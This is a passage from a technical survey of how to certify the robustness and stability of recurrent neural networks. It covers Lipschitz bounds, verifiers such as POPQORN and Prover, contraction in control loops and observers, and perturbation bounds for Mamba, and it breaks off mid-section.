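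Hamelbeck and Schiffer first unroll the network into a feed-forward one with a layer for each of the N steps. Its input is one long vector made up of the starting state h₀ and the inputs x₁, …, x_N, and its output is y_N, the last output of the sequence. If Δ marks the gap between two copies of the network, the aim is to find the smallest ρ for which they can prove

‖Δy_N‖² ≤ ρ(‖Δh₀‖² + ‖Δx₁‖² + … + ‖Δx_N‖²).

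The square root of ρ is then an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant.

The weights determine how the gaps depend on one another, except where they pass through an activation function. There, only the limits on the slope are available. If the slope lies between α and β, a gap Δv in a neuron's input and the resulting gap Δw in its output satisfy

(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0.

For tanh, with slopes between 0 and 1, this is the inequality Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 that also underlies RENs. Every neuron contributes one such inequality at every step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer give each of them a positive multiplier τᵢ and look for a ρ such that

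‖Δy_N‖² + Σ τᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≤ ρ(‖Δh₀‖² + ‖Δx₁‖² + … + ‖Δx_N‖²)

for all gaps, including combinations that the real network could never produce. In the real network the added terms are never negative, so dropping them leaves the bound they want. The condition amounts to a linear matrix inequality in ρ and the multipliers. Minimising ρ under it is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which efficient solvers exist.

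A network with one neuron that runs for one step shows what the multipliers do. Let

h₁ = tanh(0.6h₀ + 0.8x₁), y₁ = 2h₁.

The gap in the neuron's input is Δv = 0.6Δh₀ + 0.8Δx₁. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, Δv² is never larger than Δh₀² + Δx₁², and equals it in the worst case. The task is therefore to find the smallest ρ for which some τ gives

4Δw² + τΔw(Δv − Δw) ≤ ρΔv²

for all Δv and Δw. With a fixed τ above 4, the smallest possible ρ is τ²/(4(τ − 4)). Both τ = 6 and τ = 12 give ρ = 4.5, so L = 2.12. The best choice, τ = 8, gives ρ = 4 and L = 2. The proof is then a single line:

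4Δw² + 8Δw(Δv − Δw) = 4Δv² − 4(Δv − Δw)² ≤ 4Δv².

This bound is exact because tanh has slope 1 at zero and a small change in the direction (0.6, 0.8) moves the output by twice the size of the change.

With more neurons, the bound can be loose. Suppose two neurons both compute tanh(x₁) and the output is their difference, which is always 0. RNN-SDP gives L = 1, because the inequalities allow one neuron to have slope 1 while the other has slope 0. Multiplying the norms gives L = 2.

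### The starting state and the length of the sequence

The gain bound of a REN compares two runs from the same starting state, so it doesn't cover errors in that state. Hamelbeck and Schiffer count the starting state, h₀, as an input because of model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly restarts its model to predict the next stretch of time. An error in the starting state has little time to fade before the next restart. But a single constant doesn't separate the effects of starting-state and input errors, so an error of 1 in either counts equally, whatever their units.

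Each optimisation bounds only the last output, so covering every output of a 100-step sequence requires solving 100 problems, one for each length from 1 to 100, and taking the largest result. Hamelbeck and Schiffer argue that a single bound on the whole output sequence could understate the sensitivity. In their example, successive input changes of 4 and 3 lead to output changes of 5 and 0. Both sequences of changes have a Euclidean norm of 5, so the ratio over the whole sequence is 1, but the first output changed by 1.25 times the only input change that could have affected it.

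The example shows that a ratio measured on one pair of sequences can mislead, but it is not an argument against a worst-case bound. If the second input stays unchanged, the ratio over the whole sequence rises to at least 1.25. The worst case for the sequence therefore can't be lower than the worst case for any one output, so a bound on the whole sequence would also be valid for each output. The better reason for solving 100 problems is that the results are tighter than a whole-sequence bound would probably be.

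The semidefinite programs also grow with the length of the sequence. With three inputs and, say, 32 hidden units, the matrix for 100 steps has 3,532 rows and columns. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) conversely treat the layers of a feed-forward network as time steps and exploit the chain structure with a recursion, which lets the calculation scale to larger networks. An unrolled recurrent network has the same chain structure, so a similar recursion might help.

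### Three water tanks

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested RNN-SDP on networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. In the simulation, water leaves each tank at a rate proportional to the square root of its level and runs into the next tank. They generated 1,000 sequences of 100 steps each and trained 100 networks on 70% of the sequences. The training loss included a penalty that rises steeply once the norm of the recurrent matrix exceeds 1. Training could end only when the norm was below 1, so all the networks contract.

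To judge how tight the bound is, they also searched for the pair of runs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The stronger search used gradient ascent on both runs from five random starts. At length 1, the certificate was less than 1% above the largest ratio the search found. The gap grew with the length and levelled off at about 30%. These figures compare averages over the 100 networks, so an individual network may have a larger gap.

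Sensitivity was highest for the shortest sequences and settled at a lower level after about ten steps. On these averages, the largest of the 100 bounds, the one that covers every output, therefore comes from the short lengths, where the certificate is almost exact. Training may have contributed to this pattern, because the loss ignored the first 25 outputs of each sequence and so did not penalize a strong response to the starting state. For long sequences, the worst pairs had identical inputs until shortly before the end, as one would expect if the influence of early inputs fades.

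Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the 30% gap to approximations that accumulate over the steps, rather than to a weak search. The true constant lies between the two values, but the experiment doesn't determine where. They also don't compare RNN-SDP with the bound that contraction gives without optimisation. Under that bound, once the effect of the starting state has faded, the last output of a network with ‖W‖ = λ moves by at most MLₓ/√(1 − λ²) times the size of the whole input disturbance. The certificates are close to the true constant, but without this comparison it is unclear how much the semidefinite program contributed.

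Hamelbeck and Schiffer also tried to tighten the bound by taking into account that the inputs lie between −1 and 1. From this range they calculated which values each neuron's input can take at each step, and then which slopes tanh can have at those values. If a neuron's input stays between 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the slope lies between 0.18 and 0.79 instead of between 0 and 1. This lowered the bound by only 1.1% on average, probably because the permitted inputs can still bring a neuron's input to zero, where tanh is steepest. They concluded that the gain was too small to justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs.

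Random sampling did much worse than gradient ascent. For each network, the largest ratio among ten million random input sequences, each with a small random disturbance, was always below the one that gradient ascent found, and the gap grew as the sequences got longer. A rough calculation explains why. A random disturbance of 100 steps has only about a tenth of its squared size in the last ten steps. If the output depends only on those steps, the ratio can reach at most about a third of the worst case, even when the disturbance points in the worst direction there. An engineer who relied on random sampling would therefore greatly underestimate how sensitive the network is.

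### Certifying one decision at a time

Most other verifiers of recurrent networks work on classifiers. They take one input at a time and compute a certified radius within which no disturbance can change the decision, whereas the Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, bound the class scores of tanh networks, LSTMs and GRUs under input perturbations. They enclose tanh between two straight lines over the range of a neuron's possible inputs. LSTM gates multiply other quantities, as in o ∘ tanh(c), and they enclose these products between two planes. Substituting these linear bounds step by step, from the output back to the inputs, gives a lower and an upper limit for every class score. They then search for the largest perturbation radius at which the lower limit of the correct class is still above the upper limits of all the others.

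*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues) represents the possible states by zonotopes, in which each coordinate is a central value plus multiples of shared error terms between −1 and 1. If x lies between −1 and 1, ordinary interval arithmetic gives x − x a range of −2 to 2, whereas a zonotope gives exactly 0 because the shared error term cancels.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents Prover, a verifier that improves the choice of planes. Prover uses linear programming to fit a plane to 100 points sampled from the surface, then shifts the plane until it provably lies entirely on one side of the surface. It repeats this with different samples to get five candidate planes, then uses gradient descent to find the mixture that gives the best bound on the final decision. For one LSTM, this mixing raised the share of certified images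 from 39% to 89%.

The table gives one or two results for each verifier. The digit images are from MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Each image is cut into slices that the network reads one per step.

| Verifier | Network | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | Plain recurrent network, 64 units, 14 slices | All pixels | Average certified radius 0.0087; an attack needed 0.33 |
| Cert-RNN | Plain recurrent network, 32 units, 2 slices | Pixels of one slice | Average radius 0.0157; POPQORN gave 0.0084 |
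| Cert-RNN | LSTM, 32 units, 7 slices | Pixels of one slice | Average radius 0.0056 in 91 minutes; POPQORN gave 0.0054 in 1,523 minutes |
| Prover | LSTM, 32 units, 7 slices | All pixels, by up to 0.01 | 63% of images certified |
| Prover | Two-layer LSTM, 50 units per layer, spoken words | All audio samples, by up to 1/100,000 of the peak | 46% of recordings certified |

The largest network on which Ryou and colleagues ran Prover had four LSTM layers of 256 units each and classified movements from motion-sensor data. The permitted disturbances, however, were small. Prover could certify fewer than half of the recordings even against a change of 1/100,000 of the peak, which is smaller than the rounding error of a 16-bit recording at full volume.

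When Ko and colleagues disturbed all pixels, the attacks needed changes 13 to 38 times as large as the certified radius. This gap is much wider than the 30% for the tank networks, although the two figures measure different things. Contraction probably helps explain the difference. In a contracting network, an approximation error made at one step should fade over the following steps, but Ko and colleagues did not constrain their networks to contract.

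Because of this gap, a small certified radius is weak evidence that a network is fragile. Du and colleagues found smaller radii for LSTMs that read an image in more slices and concluded that these networks are less robust. The results of Ko and colleagues suggest another explanation. For their 32-unit LSTMs, going from 4 to 7 to 14 slices lowered the certified radius from 0.0202 to 0.0165 to 0.0099, while the perturbation the attack needed rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.26 to 0.31. Unless the attack also became weaker on longer sequences, the smaller radii came from a worse approximation rather than less robust networks.

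The same doubt affects comparisons between steps. Ryou and colleagues obtained smaller radii for the early slices of an image than for the late ones, which they attributed to approximation errors passing through more steps when the disturbance comes early. Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern for pen strokes but attributed it to handwriting itself, since an early point affects the position of everything drawn after it.

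Verifiers can also help make networks more robust. Du and colleagues trained a classifier of toxic comments on the worst case that interval bounds allow, which doubled its average certified radius from 0.0205 to 0.0416. Training on examples from a strong attack raised it only to 0.0238. *RNN-Guard* (2023) notes that training with certified bounds can reduce accuracy on undisturbed data, but here accuracy was 91%, compared with 90% for the original network. For text, these radii apply to the vectors that represent the words, and they are usually too small to cover replacing a word.

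Guo, Li and Farjudian (2023) bound the Lipschitz constant instead of a single decision. As Hamelbeck and Schiffer describe the method, it uses interval arithmetic to enclose all the gradients the network can have. To handle activation functions with kinks, it uses the Clarke gradient, which for ReLU at zero contains every slope from 0 to 1. The bounds are tight and rigorous and suit short sequences with few inputs, but they assume a fixed starting state.

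### One length or every length

A certificate from an unrolled network holds only for the number of steps unrolled. It does not require the network to contract, because every tanh network has a finite Lipschitz constant over a fixed number of steps. For example, the neuron that stores a bit, hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), has a constant of about 1,180 for ten steps, and this roughly doubles with each further step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore combine RNN-SDP with training that enforces contraction, which keeps the bound from growing without limit.

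A proof that covers sequences of every length needs an invariant, a statement that remains true from one step to the next. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) search for invariants automatically. For example, the network hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, with h₀ = 0 and inputs between −1 and 1, has a state that never exceeds 2 in absolute value. The state starts at 0, and if its absolute value is at most 2 at one step, it is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 at the next. Checking that one step is enough, so the verifier can work on a network without recurrence. Their prototype outperformed the previous best method by orders of magnitude. Ryou and colleagues point out that it handles only plain recurrent networks, not LSTMs.

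The disturbance bound for contracting networks is also an invariant, because if the gap between two runs is at most Lₓδ/(1 − λ), it still is after the next step. For a trained network, the matrix inequality behind RENs can be used to search for a weighted norm in which this argument works. The size of that problem depends on the number of neurons and state coordinates but not on the sequence length. If the search fails, it gives no bound, whereas RNN-SDP always gives one for the chosen length.

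Which certificate is more useful depends on how long the network runs between restarts. The RNN-SDP bound on the output error is proportional to the disturbance's total size across all steps. If every input can be off by 0.01, the bound on the error in the last output is about 0.03L after ten steps and L after 10,000. The contraction bound stays the same however long the network runs.

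## Control loops: when the network's output changes its next input

The contraction bound compares two runs of a network whose inputs are the same or differ by a known amount. In a control loop, the network's output influences what the sensors measure next, so a small change in the state also changes the later inputs. Take the contracting network

hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ.

On its own, the network hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ halves the gap between two states at every step. If the environment returns 0.8 times the last state as the next input, the loop becomes hₜ = 1.3hₜ₋₁, and the gap grows about 14-fold in ten steps.

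By the small-gain theorem, which also underlies the stability proof for R2DNs, a loop is stable if the gains of its two parts multiply to less than 1. The network above has a gain of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the feedback has a gain of 0.8, so the product is 1.6. With feedback of 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the loop hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ contracts. The theorem ignores the sign of the feedback, so feedback of −0.8 also gives a product of 1.6, even though the loop hₜ = −0.3hₜ₋₁ contracts faster than the network alone. The loop in this example is stable for any feedback between −1.5 and 0.5, but the theorem proves it only between −0.5 and 0.5.

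Text generation also closes a loop, because each word that a language model produces becomes its next input. A tiny change in the word scores can change which word is chosen and make the next input jump, so the feedback has no finite gain and the small-gain theorem does not apply. Two copies of a contracting language model that start from different states will converge if both receive the same text, but if each generates its own text, a single different word gives them different inputs from then on.

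### The network as a model of the plant

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the plant, and this model may be a recurrent network trained on recorded data. At each step the controller searches for the sequence of future controls with the best predicted outcome, applies only the first one, and searches again when new measurements arrive.

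If the model is incrementally input-to-state stable, a controller can estimate its hidden state and calculate a safety margin. No sensor measures the hidden state of a trained network, but running the network on recorded inputs from any starting state will eventually give nearly the right one. Ravasio, Sbardi and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* that the property guarantees that there are sets the state cannot leave under bounded disturbances, and that robust controllers rely on such sets. The model's errors act like a lasting disturbance, so the usual disturbance bound applies. If that bound puts a water level within 0.1 metres of the prediction, a controller that must keep the level below 1 metre can keep the predicted level below 0.9 metres.

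Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derived a condition for the GRU. Leaving out constant terms, its update is

g = σ(W_g h + U_g x), r = σ(W_r h + U_r x), n = tanh(W_n(r ∘ h) + U_n x),

h₊ = g ∘ h + (1 − g) ∘ n.

The update gate g sets how much of the old state is kept, and the reset gate r sets how much of it enters the candidate n. Each coordinate of the new state is a weighted average of its old value and a number between −1 and 1. A state that starts between −1 and 1 therefore stays there, and one that starts outside this range enters it after finitely many steps.

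Let G, R and N be the largest values that g, r and the absolute value of n can take when the inputs also lie between −1 and 1. As before, ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values. The GRU is incrementally input-to-state stable if

‖W_n‖∞(R + ‖W_r‖∞/4) < 1 − (1 + N)‖W_g‖∞ / (4(1 − G)).

The left side limits how strongly a gap in the old state affects the candidate, both directly and through the reset gate. The last term covers the update gate. A gap changes g by at most ‖W_g‖∞/4 times the gap's size, and that change affects the new state in proportion to the distance between h and n, which is at most 1 + N. Dividing by 1 − G makes the condition much stricter for networks with a long memory. For example, with R = 0.7, N = 0.8, ‖W_r‖∞ = 0.4 and ‖W_g‖∞ = 0.1, the limit on ‖W_n‖∞ is 0.97 if the update gate never exceeds 0.8, but falls to 0.125 if the gate can reach 0.95.

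For the LSTM, the same kind of calculation has to track a gap Δc in the cell and a gap Δh in the output. If F is the forget gate's largest value, the new gaps satisfy

Δc₊ ≤ FΔc + aΔh, Δh₊ ≤ Δc₊ + bΔh,

where a = ‖W_f‖∞/(4(1 − F)) + ‖W_i‖∞/4 + ‖W_z‖∞ and b = ‖W_o‖∞/4. Both gaps fade if b < 1 and a < (1 − F)(1 − b). Tracking them separately gives a better rate than taking the larger of the two. At the weight limits that Miller and Hardt used, the guaranteed factor per step improves from 0.997 to 0.94, so a gap falls to 1% in about 70 steps instead of 1,500. Terzi and colleagues had already derived conditions of this kind for LSTMs. As Bonassi and colleagues recount, that work used them to design an observer that converges and a predictive controller that stabilises the loop.

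Engineers can check the GRU condition after training or add a penalty to the training loss whenever the weights violate it. Bonassi and colleagues used the penalty on a benchmark with four water tanks and report that the network modelled the tanks very well. But a penalty only encourages stability, and Ravasio and colleagues point out that engineers still have to check the trained network. They add that the conditions are often strict enough to make the model worse. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) also calls the GRU and LSTM conditions conservative and attributes this to worst-case norm bounds.

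Matrix inequalities are less conservative but harder to impose during training. Ravasio and colleagues make this easier by fixing most of the network's weights and training only the output layer, as in an echo state network. The predicted output feeds back into the hidden state, so the output layer also affects whether the model is stable. With the other weights fixed, training becomes a convex problem, and a linear matrix inequality can enforce stability strictly. For a plant made of connected parts, such as a power network, their method can divide the training among the parts, with communication only between neighbours.

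All these methods assume that the plant is stable. A tank that a pump empties at a constant rate is a simple example of a plant that does not meet this assumption. An error of 10 centimetres in the starting level stays at 10 centimetres, so no contracting model can reproduce the tank's behaviour for long.

Some recent work relies on experiments instead. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar, 2026) uses Mamba as the predictor for a simulated oscillator, a simulated set of four tanks and a laboratory device with rotors. The controller stabilised these systems and tracked the desired outputs. It consistently outperformed an LSTM-based controller and computed its decisions much faster. These experiments show that the loop was stable under the tested conditions, whereas the predictive controllers above can use a proved bound on how far the plant strays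 from the prediction.

### The network as an observer

Revay and colleagues' observer used its hidden state directly as the estimate of the plant's state. In *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, the hidden state only has to contain the information needed for the estimate, which a feed-forward decoder then extracts.

A cart with position p and speed v illustrates this. The observer measures only the position, and its two units follow the measurement at different rates:

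ḣ₁ = κ(p − h₁), ḣ₂ = 2κ(p − h₂).

While the cart moves at constant speed v, the first unit eventually lags it by v/κ and the second by v/(2κ), wherever they started. The decoder can therefore recover the speed as 2κ(h₂ − h₁) and the position as 2h₂ − h₁. A larger κ makes the effect of the observer's starting state fade sooner but also amplifies measurement noise in the speed estimate. Noise of size δ can move each unit by up to δ, so the speed error is at most 4κδ. For δ = 0.01, this limit rises from 0.04 at κ = 1 to 0.4 at κ = 10.

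The general theorem has the same trade-off. Let ℓ be the number of time derivatives of the measurement needed, along with the measurement itself, to determine the plant's state. For the cart, ℓ is 1. The effect of the starting state fades like e^(−κt), while the upper bound on the error from persistent noise grows like κ^ℓ. In simulations of an oscillator with an unknown parameter, where ℓ = 3, the error fell until κ reached about 2 and then rose, for every decoder size. The paper attributes the rise to the steeper function that the decoder has to learn when κ is larger.

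The theorem assumes that the plant follows fixed deterministic laws, stays in a bounded region and has a state that can be determined from the measurements. For a plant with p measurements, the network also needs at least p(ℓ + 1) hidden units. Even then, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

For experiments on a real robot, the researchers built a contracting relative of the GRU:

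h₊ = h + ⅓(−2.5h + r ∘ n), with r = σ(W_r h + U_r x) and n = tanh(W_n h + U_n x).

The spectral norms of W_r and W_n were kept at 1 or below during training. In the underlying differential equation, the term −2.5h pulls two states together at rate 2.5, while r ∘ n can push them apart at a rate of at most 1 + 1/4, so the guaranteed contraction rate is 1.25. Along 26,888 steps of validation data, the measured rate in the first layer averaged 2.18 and never fell below 2.16. On these data, r ∘ n slowed contraction only slightly.

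The paper's general proof for the discrete update requires a step smaller than ⅓ for a network with these measured rates, but a direct calculation shows that the network also contracts at ⅓. In one update, the linear part keeps 1/6 of the previous gap and the nonlinear part adds at most 5/12 of it, so each layer contracts with λ ≤ 7/12, or about 0.58. The robot's network makes three updates per second, so with the same inputs, a gap in the first layer's state falls below 1% of its initial size in three seconds.

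The robot estimates its position and heading from wheel and motion sensors. Small errors in these readings add up, so the network supplies corrections. The data covered 27 kilometres in four buildings, one of which the researchers kept for testing. Both the ordinary GRU and the contracting one made the estimated paths much more accurate. The contracting GRU improved them more and its results varied less over five training runs, but it took three to four times as long to train.

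The ordinary, unconstrained GRU also forgot its starting state in all 20 trials. The paper suggests that contraction is "an emergent property of well-trained sequence models", but one task is weak evidence for such a general claim. The corrections probably depend mostly on recent wheel slip, so forgetting does little harm here, whereas tasks such as parity require networks that don't contract.

The contraction guarantee also does not cover the robot's final position estimate. The robot calculates its position by adding up the corrected movements, so every error stays in the sum. If the correction is wrong by 1 centimetre in the same direction at every step, the position is off by 10 metres after 1,000 steps, however quickly the network contracts.

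### Joining an observer to a controller

An observer usually supplies its estimate to a controller designed for the true state. By the separation principle, a linear plant remains stable when a stabilising controller uses the estimate from a converging observer. Nonlinear plants have no such general rule, because the estimation error affects the plant through the controller.

Gokhale and colleagues prove a version for contracting systems. Let s be the plant's state, u the control, y the measurement and ŝ the observer's estimate. The theorem makes four assumptions:

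- With the true state as its input, the controller makes the plant contract at some rate c_K.
- The control has a finite Lipschitz constant in the estimate, and the plant's rate of change has one in the control. Let ℓ be the product of the two.
- If the estimate is exactly right, the observer predicts exactly the plant's true motion.
- For any given control and measurement signals, the observer contracts at some rate c_O.

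The joined system then settles at its resting state s* from any start. If E is the initial estimation error, the error after time t is at most E·e^(−c_O t), and for c_K ≠ c_O

‖s(t) − s*‖ ≤ e^(−c_K t)‖s(0) − s*‖ + ℓE(e^(−c_O t) − e^(−c_K t))/(c_K − c_O).

The proof doesn't need the small-gain condition because the estimation error affects the plant, but the plant's state doesn't affect the bound on the error. By the third assumption, the true state and the estimate are two trajectories of the same observer under the same control and measurement signals. They converge at rate c_O whatever the plant does, so the error acts on the controller as a decaying disturbance.

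The plant may be unstable on its own. Take ṡ = s + u with y = s, whose state grows like eᵗ without control. The controller u = −3ŝ would give ṡ = −2s if the estimate were exact, so c_K = 2. The observer

ŝ˙ = ŝ + u + 5(y − ŝ)

reduces its error at rate c_O = 4. If the plant starts at its resting state and the estimate is off by 1, the wrong control pushes the plant at most 0.375 away before it returns.

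A wrong model causes a lasting error. If a constant force of 0.1 acts on this plant but neither the observer nor the controller includes it, the estimate stays off by 0.025, and the plant settles 0.0375 away from where it would with a correct estimate. Gokhale and colleagues prove general bounds of this kind for errors in a model's parameters, and they use a similar bound to design controllers that follow a changing target. Their theorem also covers unstable plants, but it needs a model whose errors one can bound.

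### A controller that reacts only to surprises

Reinforcement learning often trains a network whose output is added to that of a conventional controller that already stabilises the plant. For the plant s₊ = 1.2s + u with y = s, the conventional control u = −0.7s gives the stable loop s₊ = 0.5s. If the network adds 0.6y, the loop becomes s₊ = 1.1s and diverges. This network has no memory, so it is already stable on its own, and requiring that stability would not have prevented the failure. The small-gain theorem guarantees a stable loop if the network's gain is below 0.5.

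*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this restriction by changing the network's input. An observer predicts each measurement, and the network receives only the difference between the measurement and the prediction, called the innovation. The network's output is then added to the conventional control signal. The design adapts the Youla parameterization, a method from the 1970s for describing all stabilising controllers of a linear plant using one freely chosen stable system. Youla-REN uses a REN as that system.

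To see why this works, add a disturbance w to the example plant, so that s₊ = 1.2s + u + w, and use the observer

ŝ₊ = 1.2ŝ + u + 0.8(y − ŝ).

The innovation e = s − ŝ then follows e₊ = 0.4e + w. The control u cancels because it enters the plant and the observer in the same way. The network therefore cannot influence its own input, so it forms no feedback loop that could become unstable. Since the conventional controller keeps the plant stable, the whole system stays stable with any stable network, however large its gain. Because a REN is stable for every setting of its free parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the controller without losing this guarantee.

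The cancellation is exact only if the model matches the plant. If the true plant multiplies its state by 1.3 instead of 1.2, the innovation becomes e₊ = 0.4e + 0.1s + w. The plant's state now affects the network's input, which restores the feedback loop, though it is weaker than before. With the conventional control −0.7ŝ, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the network's gain is below 1.7. A REN can meet this condition if its gain bound γ is set below 1.7.

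Nonlinear plants cause a similar difficulty even when the model is exact. A disturbance can keep the estimate away from the true state, and in a nonlinear plant the effect of that error depends on the state. Because the control moves the state, it can influence later innovations. Barbara and colleagues show that if the network is contracting and has a finite gain, the whole loop does too, provided that the plant is linear or the controller can measure its full state. If the plant is nonlinear and the measurements are partial, unknown disturbances can destroy this property. The loop still contracts and has a finite gain in its response to known inputs, such as a reference path, but its response to unknown disturbances is only guaranteed to stay bounded. A suitable limit on the network's gain can restore the stronger guarantee.

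The stability guarantee is particularly useful when the reward does little to discourage instability. An error that grows by 1% per step increases by only about a third over a 30-step training run, but 20,000-fold over 1,000 steps. Barbara and colleagues tested their controllers in simulation with short training runs, rewards that do not encourage stability, and uncertain plants. They report that the controllers performed well and the loops stayed stable.

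The method requires enough prior knowledge to build a working controller and an observer before training starts, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can begin without a model. But training then cannot make the loop unstable as long as the assumptions about the plant hold.

### Limiting noise in a robot's estimate of its load

*BoBDeLaN* uses a recurrent network to help a seven-joint robot arm adapt to objects of unknown weight. The network only estimates a context, a list of ten numbers, from recent positions, speeds and torques. A conventional model predicts the torque that each joint needs, and a learned physical model uses the context to predict the additional torque due to the load. A predictive controller then plans the motion using both models.

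The researchers wanted the context to respond to a new load but not to measurement noise, so they pass the measurements through two smoothing filters and then through a REN with γ = 0.5. Each filter mixes its last output with its new input. At 50 measurements per second and the chosen setting of 2 Hz, the two filters together let through about 14% of an oscillation at 5 Hz and 4% of one at 10 Hz. In the long run, the context therefore oscillates with at most 7% of the strength of a 5 Hz disturbance and 2% of a 10 Hz disturbance, with each measurement scaled by its spread in the training data. The filters also delay the response, taking about 0.3 seconds to pass on 90% of a sudden change.

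Bounding the torque also requires assuming that the learned physical model has a finite Lipschitz constant in the context, which the REN does not ensure. The researchers estimated this constant from its largest value on recorded data, so the resulting torque limit is not guaranteed to hold. The bound also applies only when the predictions being compared are for the same fixed motion. On the robot, a changed prediction alters the motion and therefore the next measurements, and the paper claims no stability guarantee for this loop.

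In the 26-second hardware test, the robot picked up and put down dumbbells of 3 and 2 kilograms. The researchers compared the REN with an LSTM that received the same filtered measurements. They then repeated the task with artificial oscillations at 5 and 10 Hz added to the torque measurements fed to the network. The table gives averages over the seven joints. High acceleration indicates jerky motion.

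| Controller | Position error (rad) | Speed error (rad/s) | Torque error (Nm) | Acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model only | 0.033 | 0.048 | 2.97 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.015 | 0.071 | 1.85 | 2.35 |
| REN | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| LSTM, disturbed | 0.018 | 0.317 | 4.00 | 13.78 |
| REN, disturbed | 0.025 | 0.055 | 1.31 | 1.70 |

The disturbance made the robot's motion very jerky with the LSTM and raised the LSTM's torque error above that of the conventional model alone. The motion changed much less with the REN. However, the LSTM had a lower position error than the REN even under disturbance, so the REN is the better choice only if smooth motion matters more than exact position.

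In 600 simulated runs with loads of up to 4 kilograms, the LSTM again gave a lower median position error than the REN, at 0.018 against 0.029. With loads of 5 to 8 kilograms, heavier than any in training, the median errors were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066, and the REN again gave smoother motion. The optimisation inside the predictive controller failed in 3 of the 600 heavy-load runs with each network.

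The results fit the theory, since a smaller gain should make the context less sensitive to noise. But the LSTM and the REN also differ in size and structure, and the experiments did not include a REN without the gain bound or with other values of γ. The comparison therefore supports the design as a whole but does not show how much of the improvement comes from the bound.

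## Selective state-space models: bounding Mamba on streaming data

Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer for long sequences, contracts at every step, but no single contraction factor below 1 covers all its inputs. The disturbance bound Lₓδ/(1 − λ) therefore gives no finite number. This is a problem for data streams such as stock exchange orders, where a model may run for millions of steps after training on short excerpts. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, prove a different bound for a single coordinate of Mamba's state, which holds for sequences of any length and shrinks to zero as the disturbance does.

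### A cell with an adjustable timescale

A state-space model updates its hidden state by a linear rule. In S4, Mamba's predecessor, the matrices in this rule stay fixed throughout the sequence. A selective model computes some of them from each input, so it can store one input and ignore the next. Mamba's state matrix is diagonal, so each coordinate of the state evolves separately. Humphries and Midgley call the recurrence for one coordinate a cell.

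At each step, the input determines a positive timescale τₜ and a target cₜ. The cell then moves its state towards the target by taking a weighted average:

hₜ = qₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − qₜ)cₜ, with qₜ = e^(−aτₜ).

Here a is the cell's decay rate, a positive number fixed after training, and qₜ is the fraction of the old state that the cell keeps. The state moves almost all the way to the target when the timescale is large and barely changes when it is tiny. The GRU also averages its old state with a new value, but its gate depends on the old state as well as the input.

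Two copies of a cell with the same inputs have the same qₜ, so each step multiplies the gap between them by qₜ, which is below 1. But qₜ can be very close to 1, because Mamba computes the timescale as softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), where z depends on the input and can be very negative. With a = 1, z = 2 gives q = 0.12, so one step removes 88% of the gap. With a = 1 and z = −10, q is 0.99995, and 1,000 steps remove less than 5%.

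In the linear network hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, a disturbed input changes only what the step adds to the state. In a Mamba cell, it also changes how much of the old state is kept, so the states of two runs with slightly different inputs decay at different rates.

As in the GRU, averaging keeps the state between −M and M if it starts there and all the targets lie in this range. The states of two such runs therefore differ by at most 2M. But this bound is the same however small the disturbance is, so it doesn't show that small disturbances have small effects.

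### What the Lyapunov exponent leaves out

In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) prove that Mamba's recurrence does not amplify small errors exponentially, because its largest Lyapunov exponent is never positive. The result applies to rounding errors, which are larger when developers save memory by computing with 16-bit numbers, as they often do. Mamba's creators had trained it with 32-bit numbers and advised caution with lower precision.

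Humphries and Midgley point out that the proof fixes the timescales and the other input-dependent quantities at their undisturbed values. It shows what happens to an error already in the state, but not how large an error each disturbed input adds. The network hₜ = 0.99995hₜ₋₁ + xₜ also has a negative Lyapunov exponent, yet after 1,000 steps a constant input shift has moved its state by 975 times the shift.

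The experiments suggest that rounding does little harm. Halloran and colleagues switched pretrained models from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With one 16-bit format, the average change was 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. With the other, it was 0.48 and 0.41. They also report that lower precision during fine-tuning affected Mamba less than it affected comparable transformers. But transformers have no recurrent state in which errors could build up, so the similar results without fine-tuning are only weak evidence that stable recurrence protects Mamba.

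Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, allow a disturbance to change the timescale. They prove that bounded inputs keep the state bounded, and derive a bound, computable from trained weights, on the disturbance's effect. This bound grows linearly with sequence length, so it becomes useless on a long enough stream.

### Measuring the change in timescale as a ratio

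Cao and colleagues measure the change in the timescale by subtraction, whereas Humphries and Midgley measure it as a ratio. They compare an undisturbed run h with a disturbed run h′, both starting from the same state between −M and M. A prime marks the quantities of the disturbed run. The theorem uses three numbers:

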